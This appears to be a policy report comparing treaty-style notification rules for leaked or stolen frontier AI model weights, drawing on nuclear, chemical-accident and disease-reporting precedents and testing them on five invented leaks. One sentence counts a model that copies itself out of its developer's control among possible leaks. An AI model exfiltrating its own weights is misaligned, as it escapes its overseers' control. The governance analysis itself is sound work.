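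Testing the criteria on a theft might have revealed a problem with criterion 1. If a human intruder steals the weights, the AI is what was stolen rather than a cause of the theft, so an official who read criterion 1 literally would discard the case before reaching the criterion that calls for immediate escalation. Gomez and colleagues plainly don't intend this, since they name exfiltration as a reason to escalate. Putting the conditions for immediate escalation first would solve the problem.

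The military case shows a similar inconsistency. Criterion 2 excludes no fields, but the researchers discarded this case because it was military, even though its estimated severity was at the top of the scale. Under the criterion as written, they would probably have escalated it, making the count six, two and two. A government applying the framework to weights stolen from a military laboratory would need to know whether to follow the criterion as written or as the researchers applied it. The same question of whether to include weapons nearly prevented agreement on the nuclear treaty in 1986.

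### Harm that never stops

The test also revealed a weakness in triggers that depend on spread across borders. OpenAI had estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Because people use the chatbot all over the world and the harm has no clear beginning or end, it meets the cross-border criterion every week once officials have noticed it. Permanent escalation would be meaningless, but if officials get used to the harm, they may not notice when it gets worse.

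The shorter paper treats this as a separate flaw in existing rules, which assume that an incident is a single event. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banking, where fraud is also continuous and supervisors act when losses rise well above a set normal level. For chatbots, only an unusual increase in harm would be a trigger.

The finding comes from continuing psychological harm, and the solution does not carry over well to leaks. A leak of weights poses the same difficulty with borders, because a copy can go anywhere, but it happens on a particular day. Officials have no normal weekly rate of stolen frontier models from which to notice an increase. They would have to assess a single leak by something other than its spread, such as what the model can do.

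### Notice between governments

The framework does not settle who should receive an international escalation or which institution should handle it. The Future Society, a policy organisation that contributed to the work, has separately proposed a scale on which an "incident" is contained and recoverable, an "emergency" needs urgent national or even international action, and a "crisis" causes large-scale harm. A leak is hard to place on this scale because it is not recoverable, and so seems too serious for an incident, but there may be no visible emergency for months.

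Under the planned channel between the United States and China, each country would notify the other. Treasury Secretary Bessent's description covers serious incidents with each country's own superintelligence models and does not mention effects abroad, so it is closer to a trigger based on the event itself than to the one in the 1986 Convention. The description leaves open what makes an incident serious, which models count as superintelligence, and whether a stolen copy is still one of the country's own.

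The risk that a warning tips off the thief is especially high with this channel. If somebody steals an American model, China's intelligence services will be among the first suspects, and China's government is the only one that would receive the warning. The channel is better suited to accidental publication, theft by criminals, or a model that copies itself out, since both governments would have reason to want the copy contained.

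The US government would also have to know about the leak. No federal law specifically requires developers to report one, and California's and New York's laws require a report, to a state office, only after someone has been hurt. But an American developer that has signed the EU code has five days to report a theft to the EU's AI Office. That office could therefore be entitled to hear of stolen American weights months before anyone has to tell the US government.

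## Which trigger would sort leaks better?

A good trigger would require governments to report the leaks that give other states a reason to protect themselves, and few other leaks. No government appears to have applied a notification rule to a theft of frontier weights, so any comparison of rules has to use hypothetical leaks.

### Six draft rules

Five of these rules adapt the text adopted in Vienna in 1986 or ideas that delegations proposed there. The hazard list comes from other agreements.

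| Rule | Draft wording for weights |
|---|---|
| Effect trigger | A state must notify if a leaked copy has reached or may reach another country and could be significant for security there. |
| Event trigger | A state must notify of every leak, whether of all or part of a model's weights. |
| Domestic-measures trigger | A state must notify if a leak has led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. |
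| Presumption of notification | A state must notify of a leak unless it is clear that no other state will be affected. |
| Hazard list | A state must notify of any leak from a model at or above a listed level of capability. |
| Mandatory core | A state must notify if someone may have obtained a usable copy of a model that no open-weight model matches in a listed dangerous skill, and it may notify of any other leak. |

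Emergency measures could include ordering hospitals to disconnect outdated systems. A dangerous skill might be building exploits or designing pathogens. The mandatory core is deliberately narrow. A useless fragment of a file does not count, and a model stops counting once anyone can download an equally capable one. The voluntary part copies Article 3 of the 1986 Convention.

### Threshold quantities for chemicals

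Members of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body that also includes the United States and Canada, concluded a treaty on industrial accidents in Helsinki in March 1992. UNECE's *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* (2013) defines an activity as hazardous if the site holds, or is liable to hold, at least a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance, and if an accident there could cause serious effects in another country.

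The thresholds depend on how dangerous the substance is. The threshold is 25 tonnes for chlorine and 150 kilograms for methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. For ordinary flammable liquids it is 50,000 tonnes, more than 300,000 times the figure for methyl isocyanate. An inspector can check a site's stock records against these thresholds on any working day.

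The second condition makes geography matter again. UNECE's *Draft Decision on Criteria and Guidelines to Facilitate the Identification and Notification* (2000) turned it into tests of location. A site with substances that could burn, explode or release toxic gas counts if it is within 15 kilometres of a border. For some substances, a site also counts if it lies in the catchment area of a river or lake that crosses a border. A depot with 12,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which can explode, would therefore count at 10 kilometres from the border but not at 20.

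Before any accident happens, a government must tell its neighbours about each hazardous activity where an accident could affect them, and both sides must prepare emergency plans. If they disagree about whether a plant counts as such an activity, either can ask an inquiry commission for advice.

However, a state must report any accident involving hazardous substances, even at a plant below the thresholds, if it causes or could cause serious effects in another country. So the treaty uses a list for planning and an effect trigger for warnings, which makes it only a partial precedent for a hazard list.

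The planning half would be the more useful half for weights. Officials could classify models in advance, by level of skill instead of by tonnes, so they would not have to argue about a model's importance on the day somebody stole it. They would have to drop the location tests, since a copy is as dangerous 20 kilometres from a border as it is at 10.

### Diseases that states must always report

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, contain a purer example. Until 2005 they covered only three diseases, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. Since then, states have had to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing any event that may become an international health emergency.

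Four diseases need no such assessment: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS, the severe respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003. *Global Public Health Security* explains that a state must report even a single case immediately, regardless of context. A smallpox patient in a remote village may infect nobody, but the government must still report the case. It does not have to predict whether the disease will cross a border.

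For everything else, officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Officials must notify WHO if they answer yes to at least two of the questions. The amended Regulations of 2024, in a text published by the Council of the EU, also list diseases, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, that officials must always assess using these questions.

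Gomez and colleagues modelled their condition for stolen weights partly on the four diseases whose notification is automatic. The comparison is good in one respect, because a laboratory result and a developer's record of a completed transfer are both facts about the source. But a stolen model becomes less important as open-weight models catch up, while smallpox remains as dangerous as it was when governments listed it.

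### Five invented leaks

Suppose that the hazard list covers every model that can build sophisticated exploits without human help. An open-weight model reached this level last month, and the parties have not yet revised the list. Five leaks then occur:

- The secret theft: a foreign intelligence service copies the model with the strongest hacking skills in the world. The developer discovers this three weeks later and cannot tell who did it. Its government takes no emergency measures at home, for fear of alerting the thief.
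- The public posting: an employee accidentally puts a customer-service model on an open server, and thousands of people download it. Better models are already free.
- The interrupted theft: an intruder starts to copy a leading model, and the developer cuts the connection after 3 percent of the file.
- The gang's copy: an employee sells a leading model to criminals in the same country. The government orders hospitals to disconnect outdated systems. Two days later the police seize the gang's computers and find no sign of other copies.
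- The old model: a thief copies a model that led the world in hacking when it came out a year ago. Last month's open-weight model matches it in every dangerous skill.

A leak deserves a notice if it would give a reasonably well-prepared government a reason to act that open-weight models do not already give it. The secret theft clearly meets this test. So does the gang's copy, even though the police recovered it, because on the first day nobody knew whether they would or whether the gang had already passed the file on. The public posting and the old model do not meet it, because they add nothing to what attackers can already download.

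If the complete file is two terabytes, the 3 percent taken in the interrupted theft is 60 gigabytes, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in 48 seconds. The thief cannot run the model with that, because each request must pass through many layers of weights in sequence and nearly all of them are missing. Recreating them would probably cost almost as much as training a new model. But 33 such thefts by the same thief may add up to 99 percent of the file, so a rule that requires a usable copy has to count repeated thefts together.

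| Rule | Secret theft | Public posting | Interrupted theft | Gang's copy | Old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a notice worthwhile? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Effect trigger | Arguable | Arguable | No | Arguable | Arguable |
| Event trigger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Domestic-measures trigger | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Presumption of notification | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
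| Hazard list | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mandatory core | Yes | Optional | Optional | Yes | Optional |

The wording of the effect trigger lets a government report nearly all leaks or almost none, so it can argue either way about any usable copy. The presumption covers the public posting and the old model because nobody can rule out that a holder will use a copy against another state, even if the holder could have downloaded something just as good.

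### Missed dangers and needless notices

The domestic-measures trigger produces no needless notices here, but it misses the secret theft, the most dangerous of the five leaks. The government had a sensible reason to avoid visible measures at home, but avoiding them also removed its duty to warn anyone. A government can often delay such measures after a theft of weights, whereas it has little choice about protecting people after a nuclear accident near a town.

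The event trigger misses no danger and produces three needless notices. It beats the domestic-measures trigger on these five leaks if one missed danger does more harm than three needless notices, and it is hard to imagine that a missed danger wouldn't. The presumption and the hazard list do slightly better than the event trigger, because they also miss no danger and produce only two needless notices each.

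The effect trigger's score depends heavily on the official who applies it. Suppose a missed danger is as bad as 20 needless notices. A government that judged every leak correctly would score 0. One that stayed silent about the secret theft and the gang's copy but reported the two harmless leaks would score 2 × 20 + 2 = 42.

The mandatory core sorts all five leaks correctly, but this is weak evidence for it because both the rule and the leaks are invented. The rule could fail if the old model still led every open-weight model in biology but nobody had compared them. Officials would rely on the hacking tests, conclude that the model was obsolete and treat notice as optional. The hazard list and the event trigger would both require a warning, since neither releases a state from its duty when an open-weight model appears to have caught up. But they would also require needless notices when the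 older model really is obsolete.

The five leaks also don't show how often each kind would happen. If accidental postings of ordinary models were common and thefts of leading ones rare, the event trigger would look much worse than it does in the table.

### What officials can judge on the first day

Officials applying the event trigger need to know only that weights have left the developer's control. Under the hazard list, they must also look up the model's level, which somebody should have established beforehand. For the mandatory core, they also need to know whether the copy may be usable and how the model compares with the best open-weight models. Network records will often answer the first question within hours, and when they don't, it is enough that the copy may be usable. Under the presumption, officials need few facts to issue a notice but many to justify silence, which is sensible.

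The effect trigger depends on facts that nobody has on the first day, such as who holds the copy and what they want. A government can apply the domestic-measures trigger right away because it knows what measures it has ordered. But it also controls when the duty arises, because it chooses when to order them.

Experience with disease supports settling as much as possible in advance. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the four questions on 175 past events, such as the appearance of a new pathogen or a drug-resistant strain. An investigator answered the questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see those answers, then judged with hindsight whether each event had been of international concern.

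The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that mattered, but also 80 of the 129 that did not. The answers agreed with the experts' view in 96 percent of cases on travel and trade restrictions, 81 percent on international spread, and only 50 percent on whether an event was serious.

This is a problem for weights because almost any leaked copy could spread internationally, so the question that officials answered fairly well for diseases hardly distinguishes one leak from another. Officials would have to sort leaks mostly by seriousness, which they judged least well. The study's investigator applied the criteria rigidly, and a trained official who knew the context might have done better. Still, the result is a good reason to decide how serious a model's leak would be before it happens.

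Self-interest can still affect a classification made in advance. A developer might understate a model's skills to keep it off the list, but it also wants to impress customers and investors with those skills, and it has no theft to hide yet. After a theft, both the company and its government have a strong reason to find that some open-weight model is just as good. The mandatory core would therefore work better if an independent body published the comparison every month or two, so that officials only had to consult it. A procedure like the inquiry commission in the 1992 treaty could deal with disagreements in the meantime.

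### Alarm fatigue

A broad trigger might lead officials to ignore notices, a risk the Krško alert raised. Whether it would depends on how many leaks there are and how few of them matter.

In the study of disease events, about a quarter of the events mattered, and 44 of the 124 notices, a little over a third, would have been useful. If the same questions worked equally well on weight leaks, but only 5 leaks in 100 mattered, then 100 leaks would produce about 64 notices, of which 5 would be useful, or about a dozen pointless warnings for every one that deserved action.

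Edelstein and colleagues nevertheless considered so many false alarms acceptable for diseases, because missing a real emergency would be far worse and states sent few notices. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* found, for example, that by December 2011, four and a half years after the Regulations took effect, WHO had posted on its secure website 24 events that the United States had reported. That is about one every two months from a large country with good laboratories, and half of them concerned influenza.

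The number of notices about weights would depend mainly on where negotiators set the threshold. An event trigger would cover every company that trains its own model, including thousands of small ones. The mandatory core would probably produce very few notices, because only a handful of models at any time are better than every open-weight model at a dangerous skill. Alarm fatigue is therefore a good objection to the event trigger but not to the mandatory core. The hazard list would produce a number in between, which would get closer to the event trigger's the longer the list went without revision.

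### Advertising the theft

Besides tipping off the thief, a notice might help other criminals. They would learn that a copy is in circulation and could look for the seller. They would also learn that the developer's defences have a weakness, which they could try to exploit before the company fixes it.

This is a reason to limit what a notice contains and who reads it. UNECE's notification system for industrial accidents has separate forms for early warnings, further information and requests for assistance. An early warning about weights could describe what the model can do and which systems need protection without revealing how the thief got in. Other developers need that detail to protect their own weights, but they could receive it privately. The objection hardly applies to the public posting, because anyone looking for the file can already find it.

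Confidentiality rules would help somewhat. Under the 1992 treaty, a government that receives protected information must keep it confidential and use it only for the purpose it was supplied for. But the same article lets a state withhold information to protect commercial secrets or national security. Almost everything about a leading model is a commercial secret, and much of it may concern national security, so a treaty on weights that copied this article would need to specify a minimum of information that no state could withhold.

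Many officials also doubt that confidential reports stay confidential. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) covered 121 of the offices that report disease events to WHO. Fifty-three percent said that worry about what WHO would do with the information, such as passing it to other countries, had affected when they reported, and 45 percent were concerned about confidentiality. If nearly two hundred governments receive a notice about stolen weights, the thief's competitors may well hear of it. After a secret theft, the state of origin might reasonably warn a few likely targets first and everyone else some days later, as long as the treaty set a limit on the delay.

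### Would states bind themselves?

Governments may refuse any trigger that does not leave the decision to them. In 1986 the United States would not accept a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons, which led to Article 3. The 1992 treaty excludes military installations. The United States and Canada signed it but had not ratified it by November 2023.

The Health Regulations are the best evidence on the other side. According to Packer and colleagues, 196 countries have agreed to be bound by them, and so to report four diseases whatever the circumstances. Officials who use the rules seem to like this part. For *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, Anema, Druyts and colleagues (2012) interviewed 29 reporting offices and surveyed 133. Most of those interviewed found the instrument very useful, particularly for the diseases that must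 always be reported, and half of those surveyed wanted numerical thresholds to help with the other events.

But disease is easier to report than a leaked model. A case of smallpox gives a government no military advantage, and neighbours gain none by learning of it. A leading AI model may be part of a country's defences, and a government that admits losing one reveals to rivals that it may soon lose its advantage over them. States might accept a short list for commercial models while insisting that military ones be excluded, as they did for warheads.

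Even states that have bound themselves to report do so late. In the survey by Anema and colleagues, 40 percent of the offices needed clearance from two or three other people or offices before they could notify WHO. Ten years later, 69 percent of those questioned by Packer and colleagues said they usually reported within 24 to 48 hours of deciding that they had to, and 28 percent took up to 72. As reasons for delays, 40 percent mentioned damage to the country's public image and 33 percent mentioned tourism or trade, concerns that any government with leaked weights would recognise. Only 5 percent admitted ever deciding not to report a possible emergency, but the real share could be higher, because offices that had hidden something may have been less likely to answer, or to answer truthfully.

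A mandatory core requires less of states than the other rules, which makes it easier to accept. Voluntary warnings beyond that core are useful too, because a warning about an interrupted theft may reveal a method that works against other developers. States that trust one another could also agree to apply the full duty to models that the general list leaves out, just as the 1992 treaty allows governments to agree to treat an unlisted activity as if it were listed.

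The drawback is that a state can neglect optional warnings. If negotiators made the mandatory core too small to win signatures, warnings about most of the leaks that mattered would depend on goodwill.

### Lists that age quickly

Whoever writes a list of dangerous models has to keep revising it. The parties to the 1992 treaty also had to revise their list of substances, though at a slower pace. When the EU joined, it made reservations because the list differed from its own law. The Council of the EU (2014) planned to lift the reservations once the parties had amended the list. UNECE's *Amendments to Annex I of the Convention on the Transboundary Effects* replaced the list with one based on the United Nations system for classifying chemicals and in line with EU legislation.

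The drafters had expected such changes and made the list easier to amend than the rest of the treaty. An ordinary amendment needs consensus and binds only the parties that ratify it. A change to the list can pass with nine-tenths of the votes if consensus fails. It takes effect after twelve months for every party that has not objected, provided that at least sixteen parties have not objected.

Twelve months would be far too long for AI. By recent estimates, open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months, so a model could join the list, lose its lead and still be listed a year later. The treaty should therefore list skills and levels, which change slowly, and let a technical body decide which models have reached them and which ones open-weight models have matched.

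Leaving a new danger off a list is worse than keeping old models on it too long, which causes only needless notices. When SARS appeared, it was not among the three diseases that states had to report, and governments added it to the automatic list only afterwards. The four questions exist partly because officials can apply them to a disease that nobody has named. In 2024 governments added clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause, the form in which Covid-19 was first noticed, to the events that officials must assess with the four questions.

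A treaty on leaked weights needs a similar provision for models stolen before anyone has tested them. A simple rule would treat an untested model as listed if its developer trained it with as much computing power as the listed models, until tests show that it lacks the dangerous skills. This rule would miss a small model trained specifically for hacking, so the treaty could also require developers who are training a model for a listed skill to test it before training ends, so that it is classified by the time it is worth stealing.
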